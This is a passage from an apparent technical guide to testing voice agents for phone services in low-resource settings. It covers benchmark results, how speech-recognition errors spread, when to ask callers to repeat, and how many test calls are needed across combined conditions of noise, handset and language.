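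GPT Live's lead may partly reflect how it was set up. According to Artificial Analysis' *语音到语音 AI 模型与服务商排行榜*, a leaderboard for speech models, Sierra's default settings give GPT Live extra instructions and a caller whose speech the software generates in real time, while other models get neither. The leaderboard also uses a revised benchmark, *τ-Voice* 2.0, so its scores don't belong in the same table.

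Even among current agents, people's preferences are a poor guide to task completion. In an August comparison by Artificial Analysis (2026), Gemini 3.1 Flash Live had the highest preference rating but completed 74.6% of tasks, compared with 94.7% for Grok Voice Think Fast 2.0. A team that chose an agent by user preference could end up with one that fails nearly five times as often.

All the *τ-Voice* tasks are in English. *EVA-Bench Goes Multilingual* (Bogavelli, 2026) extended EVA-Bench to more languages. Le Fil IA's summary of the post, *EVA-Bench devient multilingue* (2026), reports that six systems were tested in nine languages, and their pass rate on the accuracy checks was on average 17 points lower than in English. The drop was 6 points in German, 26 in Korean and 35 in Japanese. Korean and Japanese fell this far despite having plenty of training data, so a good English score is very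 weak evidence of how the same agent would do in Odia or Luganda.

### Accents and noise in cascades

*EVA-Bench* also tested its 12 systems on 90 of its 213 scenarios with French-accented English, café noise, and both together. Seven of the systems were cascades and three were speech-to-speech models.

| Added difficulty | Change in correct records, cascades | Change in correct records, speech-to-speech |
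|---|---|---|
| French accent | −10 points | No significant change |
| Café noise | −10 points | −4 points |
| Both | −19 points | Within 5 points |

Misheard names and codes probably explain many of the cascades' failures. Across the seven cascades, the share of important values that the recogniser got right correlated strongly (0.93) with the share of calls that ended with the right record. Cascades whose recognisers got fewer than 70% of these values right completed 37% of tasks, compared with 60% for the rest. But the correlation comes from only seven systems tested on clean audio, and those with better recognisers may also have had better language models.

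The two most robust cascades lost little accuracy, and their problems, like those of the speech-to-speech models, were mostly with timing. Cascades differ in how fragile they are, so a team choosing between designs has to test the actual products.

### FormBharo

FormBharo is much closer to a village health line than any of these benchmarks. Dalmia and colleagues are piloting it in rural Maharashtra with ARMMAN, a nonprofit that runs mobile health programmes, to enrol low-income, Hindi-speaking mothers in a programme of care before and after birth. Health workers otherwise fill in the enrolment form with one mother at a time.

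The agent asks one question at a time, and each answer goes through these steps:

1. After about 0.6 seconds of silence, the agent treats the answer as finished, and a recogniser transcribes it.
2. A language model picks out every form value in the transcript, so the agent doesn't ask for something the mother has already said.
3. Fixed rules check each value. A phone number must have ten digits, for example, and a birth date must be in the past.
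4. The rules save the valid values and choose the next question, skipping any that don't apply.
5. A second language model phrases the question, and a speech synthesiser reads it out.

If a value fails the check, the agent asks again up to a set limit. After that it skips fields such as the WhatsApp number but ends the call if it can't get an essential one, such as the district or whether the mother is pregnant. It doesn't read values back, which keeps the call short but means a mother can't notice if her phone number is recorded with one wrong digit.

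The benchmark that goes with the agent uses invented personal details. Dalmia and colleagues deliberately included names that are hard to spell and numbers that people say in different ways. Five women aged 18 to 35 from Uttar Pradesh and Maharashtra, all native Hindi speakers, recorded each answer four times: in ideal conditions, with background chatter, with the microphone either close or far away, and at either a fast or a slow pace. This gave 380 recordings.

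Software then joins the recordings into calls. The form has 12 fields, but each call covers 8 to 11 of them, depending on the answers. For example, a pregnant caller gives the month of pregnancy, while a new mother gives her child's name and date of birth. There are 48 possible paths through the form, so five speakers and four conditions make 960 calls.

The design is useful because each woman recorded the same answers in every condition and could adjust her voice to the difficult ones. These nearly matched recordings could show how much clinic chatter affects results for a Hindi speaker. But Dalmia and colleagues publish only scores pooled across all four conditions, so the effect of the chatter is unknown. A breakdown by condition would also have to separate near from far recordings and fast from slow speech, because the distance and speed groups each combine the two.

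The test audio is probably also cleaner than a real call. The recordings have 16,000 samples a second, while the phone line delivers 8,000 to the live agent.

### The 41-point drop

FormBharo is best known for finding that form completion, the share of fields that are correct at the end of the call, fell by up to 41 percentage points when the language models worked from real speech. Dalmia and colleagues compared 11 language models using exact transcripts and then transcripts from three recognisers. These are the results for five of the models.

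| Language model | Exact transcript | Scribe v2 | Saaras v3 | Nova-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100.00% | 92.50% | 90.74% | 87.09% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.95% | 89.37% | 89.97% | 84.73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.66% | 93.01% | 91.55% | 84.54% |
| GLM-5.1 | 99.56% | **58.66%** | 90.92% | 86.09% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 92.83% | 91.84% | 90.39% | 83.37% |

The 41-point drop occurred when GLM-5.1 was paired with Scribe. Of the other 32 pairings, 25 lost between 7 and 16 points and seven lost less. The problem lies in the combination, because GLM-5.1 did about as well as the other models with the other two recognisers, and the other ten models all kept at least 89% of fields correct with Scribe.

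Dalmia and colleagues don't explain what went wrong. Scribe may write something in a way that GLM misreads, or the run may have been faulty. The researchers tested each pairing only once, through an online service that can give different answers to identical requests, so the obvious next step is to rerun this pairing.

The typical loss measures how much using speech recognition reduces this agent's performance overall, not the effect of noise alone. The comparison is between perfect text and real speech, and a quarter of that speech was recorded in ideal conditions.

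The choice of recogniser mattered more than most choices of language model. The median model lost 7.4 points with Scribe, 7.7 with Saaras and 13.6 with Nova-3. Nova-3 had the lowest word error rate of the five recognisers tested, 82.6%, so a team going by that measure would have picked it. Errors at such a high rate must be largely harmless differences in writing. When a language model discarded mismatches between words that meant or sounded the same, Nova-3's error rate was 10.4%, against 6.2% for Scribe.

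### How errors spread and cancel

Errors seem to multiply as they pass through the system. With Scribe's transcripts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 handled 98.9% of individual answers correctly but got only 93.0% of form fields right. Dalmia and colleagues attribute this gap to uncorrected errors accumulating over a call.

The way they count answers probably explains much of the difference. They score each distinct point in a conversation once, even if many calls pass through it. Working through the form's branches gives 94 points for each speaker in each condition. Every call begins with the caller's name, so that question counts once. The final question, about the last digits of her national ID, counts 48 times because it can follow 48 different conversation histories.

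If the recogniser mishears one speaker's clinic, that is a failure at one of her 94 points, or about 1%. But the clinic is a field in all 48 of her calls, and an average call has just under ten fields, so about 10% of her form fields would be wrong. Sonnet failed at only 20 of the 1,880 points. If all 20 were names of people, districts or clinics near the start, about 10% of all fields would be wrong, so the actual 7% is easy to explain without accumulation.

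A few recordings therefore strongly affect the results. The published margins of error for form completion are mostly under one percentage point, but they don't account for how much the results might differ for speakers other than the five recorded.

In a live call, one mistake could lead to others. If the agent wrongly records that a mother isn't pregnant, it will ask for her child's name and birth date, and never ask how many months pregnant she is. The benchmark can't fully reproduce this because its calls follow a fixed script, so the next recording plays regardless of what the agent understood.

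Later steps can also correct a language model's errors. With exact transcripts, Gemini 3 Flash handled 96.0% of individual answers correctly but completed 100% of fields. In every mistake, it returned a number as text, which the fixed rules converted before saving. Testing the language model alone would have counted these errors even though they never reached the form.

Some models did better with a recogniser's transcript than with a perfect one. GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy on individual answers rose from 92.3% with the perfect transcript to 96.8% with Scribe's. Scribe may write numbers in a form that is easier to extract, though Dalmia and colleagues don't offer this explanation.

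The rules can only repair errors they can detect. They can reject a phone number with nine digits, but a ten-digit number with one wrong digit passes, and so does a misheard village name. This is probably why they help a lot with badly formatted output but little with misheard speech.

The ranking of models changes as a result. GPT-5.5 was the best at extracting values from exact transcripts, but it came tenth of 11 on form completion with Scribe. Mistral Medium 3.5 rose from last on form completion with exact transcripts to sixth with Scribe. A team that picked the best-scoring model for each part separately might not get the best agent.

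Gemini Pro had the highest form completion with Scribe (93.5%) but was too slow for Dalmia and colleagues, who wanted 95% of responses from this step within five seconds. They chose Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was half a point less accurate than Sonnet but faster and less than half the price per turn.

Completion rates from the pilot have not yet been published. Callers in the pilot will give partial answers, change their minds and sometimes call from a noisy room with the phone held far away, and the benchmark includes none of these.

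### Correct fields and correct forms

FormBharo's 92.5% with Gemini 3.5 Flash isn't directly comparable to the much lower scores on *τ-Voice*, because only FormBharo gives partial credit. A form with nine of its ten fields right scores 90% on FormBharo, but *τ-Voice* would count it as a failure.

If a form has ten fields and 92.5% of fields are correct, there are 0.75 errors per form on average. The share of fully correct forms could still be anywhere from 25% to 92.5%, depending on whether the errors are spread across many forms or concentrated in a few.

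| How the errors fall | Fully correct forms |
|---|---|
| All in a few forms that are completely wrong | 92.5% |
| Independently of each other | 46% |
| Never more than one to a form | 25% |

Dalmia and colleagues don't report how many forms were fully correct. They could calculate this number from their existing results, and it would show how many mothers the agent could enrol without anyone checking the form.

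Partial credit is still useful because it separates a form with one mistake from a form with nine, so testers can detect an improvement with fewer calls. It also suits a programme in which a health worker checks each form, because correcting one field takes her much less time than starting again.

A score that counts every field equally can mislead when some fields matter more than others. If the farmer's record has the right product, plot and time but has "fifty" for the dose, it scores 75%, and the neighbour still mixes the wrong dose. A team should decide which fields can cause harm if they are wrong and report the error rate for each.

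It should also count wrong and missing values separately, because both lose the same credit. A health worker can notice a missing WhatsApp number and ask for it. If the number is wrong, the form looks complete, and messages about the mother's pregnancy could go to a stranger.

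## Asking the caller to repeat

A voice assistant that can't tell whether a farmer said "fifteen" or "fifty" can ask her to repeat it. That takes her a few seconds and may save her crop, but an assistant that asks about everything will tire her. A test therefore has to record how often the assistant asks, whether it needed to and whether asking helped.

### What counts as asking again

The ask-repeat rate is the share of user turns after which the agent asks the user to repeat, rephrase or spell something. If a farmer speaks ten times in a call and the agent says "Sorry, how much?" after one of those turns, the rate is 10%.

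There doesn't seem to be a standard measure of how often a system asks callers to repeat themselves, and researchers count different things. Ivry and colleagues count every user turn after the opening instruction. Ray and Barres (2026), in *τ-Elicitation*, add up an agent's spelling requests and read-backs. Parashar, Jyothi and Sarawagi (2026), in *Ask, Don't Guess*, count interruptions and repeated words per minute of audio. A team that publishes a rate should therefore also publish its counting rules.

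The rate excludes confirmations, such as "Fifteen millilitres, is that right?", because they give the farmer a value to check. It also excludes questions that the task requires anyway, such as "Which field should he spray?" Confirmations still take time, so they need a separate count.

A request to spell something can be part of the task or a request to repeat. *τ-Voice* instructs its agents to have customers spell names, email addresses and IDs the first time, and to ask for the spelling again if the identity check fails. Only the second request should count toward the ask-repeat rate.

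Ten callers who each repeat themselves once produce the same rate as one caller who does it ten times. Repeating ten times is much worse for the caller, so it's worth also reporting the share of calls in which the agent asks for the same thing three or more times.

### Good hearing or silent guessing

Whether a question was useful depends on what the agent had understood before it asked.

| | Agent asks | Agent doesn't ask |
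|---|---|---|
| Dose wrong or missing | Useful question | Silent guess |
| Dose right | Unnecessary question | Smooth turn |

A voice service can have a low ask-repeat rate because it understands callers the first time or because it guesses without asking them to repeat. Suppose 100 farmers each tell three services a dose. Each service asks for a repeat only when it has the dose wrong, and one repeat always corrects the error.

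| Service | Right first time | Requests to repeat | Wrong doses saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hears well | 95 | 5 | 0 |
| Hears badly and guesses | 70 | 5 | 25 |
| Hears badly and asks | 70 | 30 | 0 |

The first two services have the same ask-repeat rate, but one prevents 25 wrong doses. The third asks callers to repeat six times as often and prevents none. The rate therefore means little unless it is reported with task completion and violations.

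To fill in the four cases, a tester needs to know what the agent had captured before it checked anything. Ray and Barres log this in their benchmark of 200 short English calls, in which an agent collects missing values, such as names, dates and medicines, from a simulated caller. The caller spells accurately and corrects wrong read-backs but never volunteers information.

They report how often each agent got a value wrong on first capture and how often it then checked the value by asking for the spelling or reading it back. Multiplying those rates gives a rough estimate of how often each of the four cases occurs.

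| Agent | Wrong, checked | Wrong, not checked | Right, checked | Right, not checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime-2, highest reasoning setting | 46% | 23% | 16% | 16% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 42% | 23% | 18% | 18% |
| Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 | 39% | 3% | 56% | 2% |

GPT and Gemini left errors unchecked in nearly a quarter of all values. Grok rarely left an error unchecked, but only because it checked almost every value, including correct ones.

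When agents checked an error, they often stuck to the original mistake or replaced it with another. GPT corrected only 27% of the errors it checked, Gemini 37% and Grok 24%. An agent that received the same conversations as text completed all 200, so the task itself wasn't the difficulty.

### When a question is worth asking

Asking makes sense when it is expected to prevent more loss than it causes. Let p be the chance that the service has the value wrong, r the chance that repeating fixes an error, L the loss from leaving the error in place and c the loss from asking.

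If the agent doesn't ask, the expected cost is pL. If it asks, the caller pays c, and the error survives with probability p(1 − r), so the expected cost is c + p(1 − r)L. Asking is cheaper when:

p × r × L > c

Dividing by r and L gives the threshold for p:

p > c / (r × L)

Suppose an error is as much trouble as 20 extra turns of conversation, and asking the caller to repeat adds one turn. If repeating always works, the agent should ask whenever the chance of an error is above 5%. If repeating works half the time, the threshold rises to 10%. If it works 25% of the time, which is close to what GPT and Grok achieved in the τ-Elicitation calls, the threshold is 20%. An agent that is bad at using the answers should therefore ask less often, although improving how it uses them would be better.

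The threshold also depends on how bad it is to get the value wrong. Suppose repeating always works. If a wrong pesticide dose is as bad as 200 turns, the threshold is 0.5%, so the agent should check practically every dose. If a misspelt first name is only as bad as two turns, the threshold is 50%.

This rule assumes that asking never replaces a correct value with a wrong one. Suppose it does so for 2% of correct values. If an error is as bad as 20 extra turns and repeats work half the time, the threshold rises from 10% to about 13.5%.

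People seem to weigh similar things. Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) model the decision in *Act or Clarify?* using expected regret, the amount someone expects to lose by acting now instead of with full information. In the farmer's case, that is pL. The researchers gave 120 people written scenarios in which a friend asks for something, such as a pot from a kitchen cabinet, and had them rate how likely they were to ask for clarification or act.

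Having two possible cabinets instead of one raised the rating for asking by about 20 points out of 100, but a third cabinet made no difference. Making the consequences of a mistake more serious, for instance by having people break down a door with a sledgehammer, raised it by only about four points. The requests were unclear rather than badly heard, and nobody had to ask a real person. Still, the small effect of more serious consequences is a reason to explicitly set the threshold for asking a caller to repeat a pesticide dose, instead of copying how people behave.

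### Noticing that something is missing

The rule is only as good as the estimate of p, and a model that answers well may be bad at detecting that it has missed something. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pardon?*, tested seven models on questions about 2,000 recordings, half of them short conversations and half longer passages.

Each recording had two damaged copies. One had noise over a minor word such as "the", so a listener could still answer the question. The other had noise over the answer, and people confirmed that they couldn't work it out. On these unanswerable copies, a model earned a full point for identifying what was missing and asking for it, half a point for a plain "I don't know" and nothing for an answer. The table shows the repair scores of four of the models as percentages of the maximum.

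| Model | Short: correct answers | Short: repair score | Long: correct answers | Long: repair score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | 99.5% | 63.0% | 65.7% | 11.2% |
| GPT-4o | 91.5% | 25.4% | 43.8% | 36.2% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 82.2% | 6.2% | 40.6% | 11.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 77.3% | 1.0% | 53.5% | 5.4% |

Qwen2.5-Omni answered more than three-quarters of the short questions correctly but almost never reported that an answer was missing. In one recording, a speaker says she likes Miami and asks which city the other person likes. When noise covered the reply, the models named a city anyway.

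Huang and colleagues combine correct answers (C) and repair (R) into a single score, 2CR / (C + R). This score stays close to the lower of the two, so a model that never asks can't make up for it by answering well. Gemini scores 77.2 on the short recordings and 19.1 on the long ones.

The repair scores may not predict how models behave on phone calls. A model could score 50% by refusing every question and never asking for a repeat. But the prompt told models to answer a question about a recording, so they weren't talking to the speaker. An agent with instructions for phone calls might ask more often. The models are also old.

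Most models did better when the noise covered a longer stretch around the answer. This result probably does carry over, since a short gap is easier to overlook and losing the end of "fifteen" leaves a very short one. Telling the models to transcribe the audio first helped little.

A cascade can use its recogniser's confidence score to estimate p, but this fails when the recogniser is confident and wrong. In *Proactive for Uncertainty*, Peng, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared a standard confidence measure with detectors they trained on the recogniser's internal signals. On clean recordings of financial calls, with both methods wrongly flagging about 4% of correct words, the confidence measure caught 24% of the misrecognised words and the detectors caught 58%. On accented English, with about 1% of correct words flagged, the figures were 13% and 39%.

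Confidence scores also can't flag words that the recogniser drops, because only words in the transcript are scored. A service that relies on these scores may therefore never ask the caller to repeat a missing dose.

### Asking about the right words

If the assistant says "Please repeat", the farmer has to say the whole instruction again, and any word could be misrecognised. Asking "How many millilitres?" limits the reply to the amount.

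Parashar and colleagues built a system that does this while someone is still talking. Its steps are:

1. A recogniser transcribes the speech as it arrives.
2. A second model estimates which words a cleaner recording would fix. It learned this from speech recorded by a distant and a nearby microphone at the same time.
3. The system weighs the expected corrections against a cost for each interruption and each repeated word, much like the threshold rule above.
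4. It quotes the words on either side of the gap, as in "I didn't catch what you said between 'mix' and 'of the spray'."
5. A language model uses the reply to edit only the doubtful words.

Training the system to ask callers to repeat themselves when a cleaner recording would fix the error avoids some pointless requests. For example, if a recogniser confuses two words that sound identical, hearing them again won't help.

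They tested the system on English recordings of meetings and dinner parties, and measured burden as the number of interruptions per minute plus 0.05 for each repeated word. In the AMI meetings, where the distant microphone gave a WER of 30%, questions removed 23% of the errors when the replies were synthetic speech, which would lower WER to about 23%. When the replies came from the speaker's own headset recording, questions removed 16% of the errors, which would lower WER to about 25%.

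Both results required a burden of about six a minute. If each reply contains four words, that means one interruption every 12 seconds, which few callers would tolerate. A language model that corrected the transcript without asking questions removed 6% of the errors, and the system needed a burden of about two a minute to beat it. The task is easier for a phone service, which needs to check only a few values and can wait for the end of a turn.

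Targeted questions can go wrong. In one example, the system asked about the word "menu", which was already correct in the transcript. The speaker repeated it, and the language model deleted it. In another, the recogniser wrongly transcribed the reply as "For hell yeah, the whistle", and the original error stayed in the transcript.

Peng and colleagues also adapt the question to the apparent cause. If noise is the problem, their system asks the user to repeat the words or move somewhere quieter. If the audio is clear but the recogniser doesn't cover the word or the accent, the system asks for a spelling or another explanation. They simulated users who answered up to three rounds of questions.

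| Recordings | WER, no correction | Language model alone | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial calls with noise | 17.6% | 17.1% | 12.1% |
| Indian-accented English | 6.1% | 5.8% | 4.7% |
| Newspaper text read aloud | 4.2% | 3.8% | 3.8% |

On clean newspaper speech, a language model did as well without asking the speaker to repeat anything. A model can often infer a misheard word from context, but it can rarely infer a pesticide dose that way.

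The study doesn't include an agent that always says "please repeat", so it can't show how much identifying the cause helps. The noisy calls offer some indirect evidence: when the system got the cause wrong, WER still fell about 60% as much as when it got the cause right. Failing to notice errors did more damage than misidentifying the cause. In about a quarter of the noisy utterances that contained an error, the system flagged nothing, asked nothing and left the transcript unchanged.

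### Repeating into the same noise

If the farmer repeats the dose beside the same pump, the service may well get it wrong again. The callers it gets wrong are the ones with the loudest pumps, the worst phones or the accents it handles badly. If it got 30 of 100 doses wrong at first and errors on the second attempt were independent, about nine of those 30 would be wrong again. If repeating fixes only 20% of the errors, 24 wrong doses remain.

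An agent may also treat a repeated error as confirmation. If noise hides the final "n" in "fifteen" both times, the agent may transcribe "fifty" twice and become more confident in the wrong number.

Researchers mostly assume that the second attempt is easier to hear. Parashar and colleagues took the replies from a headset microphone, which was much closer to the speaker than the microphone that had caused the errors. Peng and colleagues used a clean synthetic voice for the replies, so their result on noisy calls is closest to what would happen if the caller could step away from the noise.

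When the synthetic replies imitated the original Indian-accented speakers, final WER was 5.15% instead of 4.72%, which removed about a third of the benefit. The imitation kept only part of each accent, so the loss with real callers could be larger.

Agents don't necessarily check more often when a caller's voice is hard to recognize. In the τ-Elicitation calls, each agent's success rate was 15 to 28 percentage points lower with its worst caller voice than with its best, but no agent checked more often with the worst one. Only Grok checked more in noise. Better error detection would also be unfair in one respect, because people with unfamiliar accents would have to repeat themselves more. Testers should compare both error rates and how often agents ask for a repeat across groups of speakers.

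Each further attempt helps less than the one before. *Towards Human-Like Interactive Speech Recognition With Agentic Correction and Semantic Evaluation* simulates users who notice an error and explain the correction aloud. The table gives the share of sentences whose meaning was still wrong.

| Corrections allowed | English | Mandarin–English test set | Spontaneous Mandarin–English |
|---|---|---|---|
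| 0 | 21.5% | 28.6% | 19.7% |
| 1 | 12.4% | 10.3% | 10.8% |
| 3 | 7.0% | 4.0% | 6.6% |
| 10 | 3.5% | 1.4% | 4.2% |

In English, the first correction fixed 42% of the faulty sentences. The next two each fixed about 25% of those that remained, and later ones averaged under 10%. If an agent's questions worked at those rates and an error was as bad as 20 extra turns, the chance of an error would have to be at least 12% to justify the first question, 20% for the next two, and more than 50% for later ones. That supports a limit of two or three attempts, after which the agent should try something else. The simulated users knew the correct text and always explained the error, so each attempt would probably fix fewer errors with real callers.

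To measure r under realistic conditions, a tester can run the same calls twice, once with the pump noise stopping before the reply and once with it continuing. The difference between the two results shows how much the service depends on the caller finding a quiet place.

### Spelling, the keypad or a person

When a plain repeat fails, the agent can change what it asks for.

| Method | Best suited to | Main weakness |
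|---|---|---|
| "Please repeat" | A brief noise over much of the sentence | Every word can go wrong again |
| Asking for one value | A missing dose, date or place | The agent must know which part is doubtful |
| Spelling | Unusual names and codes | Callers who can't read may be unable to spell |
| Keypad | Doses, phone numbers and choices from a short list | Little use for names or descriptions |
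| Transfer to a person | Costly errors that survive two attempts | Staff time and waiting |

Spelling and read-backs seem to work best together. Ray and Barres looked at 347 values that agents got wrong on the first capture. The final value was correct in 10% of cases when the agent checked nothing, 24% when it only asked for spelling, 26% when it only read the value back and 35% when it did both. The agents chose when to use each method, so the kinds of values involved may explain part of the difference.

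The evidence is firmer that explicit instructions help. When agents were required to ask, have the value spelled or read it back, correct it and get a confirmation, their success rate in ordinary conditions rose by 15 to 37 percentage points. The share of tasks they completed in all three conditions (ordinary, noisy and interrupted calls) rose from 14–41% to 37–54%. Even with a perfectly cooperative caller, the agents still failed 46–63% of tasks in at least one condition.

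Spelling can also fail. In one example from Peng and colleagues, the user said "We were dunzo" and then spelled D-U-N-Z-O, but the final transcript contained "Zoe". The equivalent for numbers is to say each digit separately, as in "one five" for "fifteen", which removes the confusion with "fifty" and doesn't require the caller to read.

Medicine names were the hardest values for agents to get right in τ-Elicitation. Without the prescribed routine, agents got them right in all three conditions only 2% of the time, compared with 60% for dates. The agents had no list of medicines to consult. A farm service usually knows which pesticides are sold locally, so its agent can offer the two closest matches and let the farmer choose.

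The keypad is the obvious fallback for entering a dose because it avoids speech recognition. Testers should check that the service accepts key presses during a spoken conversation and that the farmer can find the keys with the phone at her ear.

The same decision rule applies to transferring the call. If a transfer is as bad as ten turns but always solves the problem, and an error is as bad as 20 turns, a transfer is worthwhile once the chance of an error is above 50%. The agent should pass on what it has already collected and mark the doubtful value, so that the farmer doesn't have to start again. Dalmia and colleagues instead have FormBharo skip the field or end the call when it runs out of retries, which leaves the health worker to follow up.

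### Airtime and hang-ups

The prescribed routine in τ-Elicitation added 21 to 28 seconds per call. An extra 25 seconds on each of 10,000 calls a month would add about 69 hours of airtime. If the provider pays two US cents a minute, that is about $83 a month, which is small compared with the harm from a few wrong doses. If callers pay, the extra 25 seconds may use up someone's credit before the dose is saved.

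There is very little evidence on how many people hang up because an agent keeps asking. The studies of repair described here simulate their callers or replies. Peng and colleagues tested a simulated user with limited patience who sometimes refused to answer, and the quality of the final answers hardly changed. But that user typed its replies and, unlike some real callers, had no farm work to get back to.

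Even a small chance of losing the caller raises the threshold for asking. Suppose one in 20 callers hangs up when the agent asks for a repeat, and an abandoned call is as bad as an error that wastes 20 turns. The expected loss from asking is then two turns instead of one (1 + 0.05 × 20), so the threshold doubles from 5% to 10% if repeating always works.

A team can log the agent's last words before every hang-up and compare requests to repeat with other questions at the same stage of the call. This comparison could overstate the effect of asking, because callers in noisy places are more likely to be asked to repeat and may also be more likely to give up for other reasons. A fairer trial would randomly assign calls to a lower or higher threshold for asking, keep the more cautious threshold for values that could cause harm if misheard, and count abandoned calls as failures in both groups.

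## Combining conditions into one test

A team that tests noise, old phones, weak signals and code-switching separately still doesn't know how often calls will succeed when these problems occur together. On a free phone line for farmers in western Kenya, for example, callers might book tractors, ask about pests and leave instructions for the people who spray their fields. They would speak mostly Swahili, with English words for products and doses. A farmer might call from beside a loud pump, on an old phone with a weak signal.

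### Cutting 96 conditions to 15

Suppose the team chooses these levels of difficulty:

| Difficulty | Levels |
|---|---|
| Noise (SNR) | Above 20 dB, 10–20, 5–10, 0–5 |
| Phone | Recent smartphone, cheap smartphone, new feature phone, old feature phone |
| Packet loss, in three-packet bursts | 0%, 5%, 10% |
| Language | Swahili only, Swahili with English |

That makes 4 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 96 combinations, or cells. Detecting a ten-point fall in task completion takes roughly 300 calls per cell (calculated below), so the full matrix needs 28,800 calls, or 1,920 hours at four minutes each.

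Even calls made by software cost money. The agents that Meyer and colleagues tested cost between $0.05 and $0.63 a call, excluding phone charges, so running the matrix would cost about $1,500 to $18,000. A team might afford that once with a cheap agent, but not after every update or with real speakers and handsets. Even *EVA-Bench*, from the large software company ServiceNow, made only 270 calls per system in each difficult condition, compared with 1,065 in clean audio, to keep the work feasible.

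The farm line's team can cut the matrix in three stages:

1. **One change at a time.** The baseline is a quiet call in Swahili on a recent smartphone with no packet loss. Changing one difficulty to each of its other levels adds nine conditions.
2. **Likely combinations.** The team adds the four combinations that are most common among its callers.
3. **The worst case.** The last condition combines the level of each difficulty that did most damage in the first stage. The oldest phone may not be the worst one.

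This gives 15 conditions. With a second run of the baseline, the test takes 4,800 calls, a sixth of the full matrix.

Testers need real calls to find the likely combinations, because difficulties tend to occur together. When 30% of calls are noisy, 30% come from feature phones and 30% lose packets, only 2.7% would have all three problems if the problems were unrelated. The figure could be as high as 30% if they all affect the same farmers in the same remote fields.

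Another way to shrink the matrix is to keep only an easy and a hard level of each difficulty and test all 16 combinations. Lin and colleagues took this approach in μ-Bench, their test of agents with several users, where they turned 100 scenarios into 800 cases by crossing group size, speech with or without natural stumbles, and the amount of follow-up. With this design, every call counts towards every comparison, so each cell needs far fewer calls. However, it drops the middle levels, which a team needs to find the noise level at which errors start to climb. It is therefore better for deciding what to fix first than where the service is safe to use.

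### When effects don't add up

Suppose noise alone lowers completion from 80% to 70%, and packet loss alone lowers it to 74%. Adding the two decreases predicts 64% for calls with both. The difference between that prediction and the measured result is called an interaction.

If noise and packet loss make the same calls fail, completion may stay close to 70%. But a recogniser can often identify a noisy word from the sounds around it. If packet loss removes those sounds, completion could fall to 50%. Noise also makes the agent ask for more repeats, and each repeat is another chance to lose the dose.

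Both patterns are plausible, and the evidence is mixed. When *EVA-Bench* tested cascades with an accent and noise together, the loss was almost exactly the sum of the two separate losses. In *τ-Voice*, the separate losses for xAI's system added up to 16 points, but it lost only 10 when all the difficulties were present.

Adding the losses from each condition also stops making sense when they are large. If two difficulties each cut call completion from 80% to 40%, adding the losses predicts that no calls will succeed. Multiplying predicts 20%, because each difficulty halves completion. The team should write down which method it is using before it sees the results, or it can find an interaction just by switching methods.

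Detecting a ten-point interaction between two conditions in an unpaired test takes around 2,300 calls, about four times the 580 needed to detect a ten-point effect of a single condition. Four conditions make six possible pairs. For most teams, it's more useful to test the combinations that callers face and accept the result without working out what explains it.

A team also can't safely reuse another service's list of harmless conditions. In μ-Bench, extra rounds of clarification raised Grok Voice 3.0's success rate by 15% in relative terms and lowered Seeduplex 3.0's by 22%.

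### How many calls

The number of calls depends on the smallest fall the team wants to detect and on how often it is willing to be wrong. The usual choices are 5% significance, which means a false alarm one time in 20 when nothing has changed, and 80% power, which means detecting a real fall of the chosen size four times in five. If different requests are used in each condition, and completion falls from p₁ to p₂:

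calls per condition = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

The values 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the chosen significance level and power. Detecting a fall from 80% to 70% requires a sample size of about 290, while a fall from 80% to 75% requires about 1,090, so halving the fall nearly quadruples the sample size.

Matched pairs usually need fewer. What matters is how many requests succeed only in the baseline (w, for worse) and how many succeed only in the difficult condition (b, for better):

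pairs = (1.96√(w + b) + 0.84√(w + b − (w − b)²))² / (w − b)²

All three rows below describe the same fall from 80% to 70%.

| Pairs that get worse | Pairs that get better | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 76 |
| 15% | 5% | 154 |
| 24% | 14% | 296 |

The last row assumes that a request's result in one condition is unrelated to its result in the other, so pairing saves no calls per condition. Voice agents can be erratic enough for this to matter. For the median system that Meyer and colleagues tested, 45 of 100 tasks passed in some of their three runs and failed in others, although the background sound also changed between runs. Running the baseline twice shows how erratic the team's own agent is, and the same baseline calls can serve as the clean half of all 14 comparisons.

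*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) derives a more general formula for paired tests of language models that also allows for several runs of each question. *evalci* (2026), a free Python library, does the unpaired calculation and can simulate cases where some requests are hard for both systems.

### Ten calls from one speaker

These formulas treat every call as independent, but ten calls from one farmer aren't. If the recogniser struggles with her accent, it will probably struggle in all ten. The adjustment is:

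multiplier = 1 + (calls per speaker − 1) × within-speaker correlation

With ten calls per speaker and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, so the unpaired test needs 551 calls per condition instead of 290.

| Calls per speaker | Multiplier | Calls per condition | Speakers per condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 290 | 290 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 406 | 82 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 551 | 56 |
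| 20 | 2.9 | 841 | 43 |

Going from 10 calls per speaker to 20 saves only 13 speakers and adds 290 calls. If finding a speaker costs ten times as much as a call, about 10 calls per speaker is cheapest.

Pairing cancels out a speaker's general level but not her sensitivity to noise. For example, a farmer with a soft voice may lose all ten requests beside the pump. This effect can be large. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) reports that the multiplier ranged from 2.4 to 12.4 for code-editing tasks with 13 paired runs each. At the top of that range, 13 runs gave little more information than one.

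If the farm line's multiplier is 1.9, it needs 293 pairs instead of 154. Thirty speakers making ten requests each would provide 300, which is where the figure of 300 calls per condition comes from. The speakers shouldn't all record the same ten requests, because one difficult product name would then affect 30 results. Drawing the requests from a pool of 100 would avoid most of this problem.

To calculate the margin of error, the team can resample by speaker. Software draws 30 speakers at random from the original 30, so some may appear more than once and others not at all, then recalculates the fall in completion using all of each chosen speaker's pairs. It repeats this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. The method works equally well for WER or the ask-repeat rate. With only five or six speakers, the interval will usually be too narrow, because resampling can't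 add kinds of voices that are missing from the original group.

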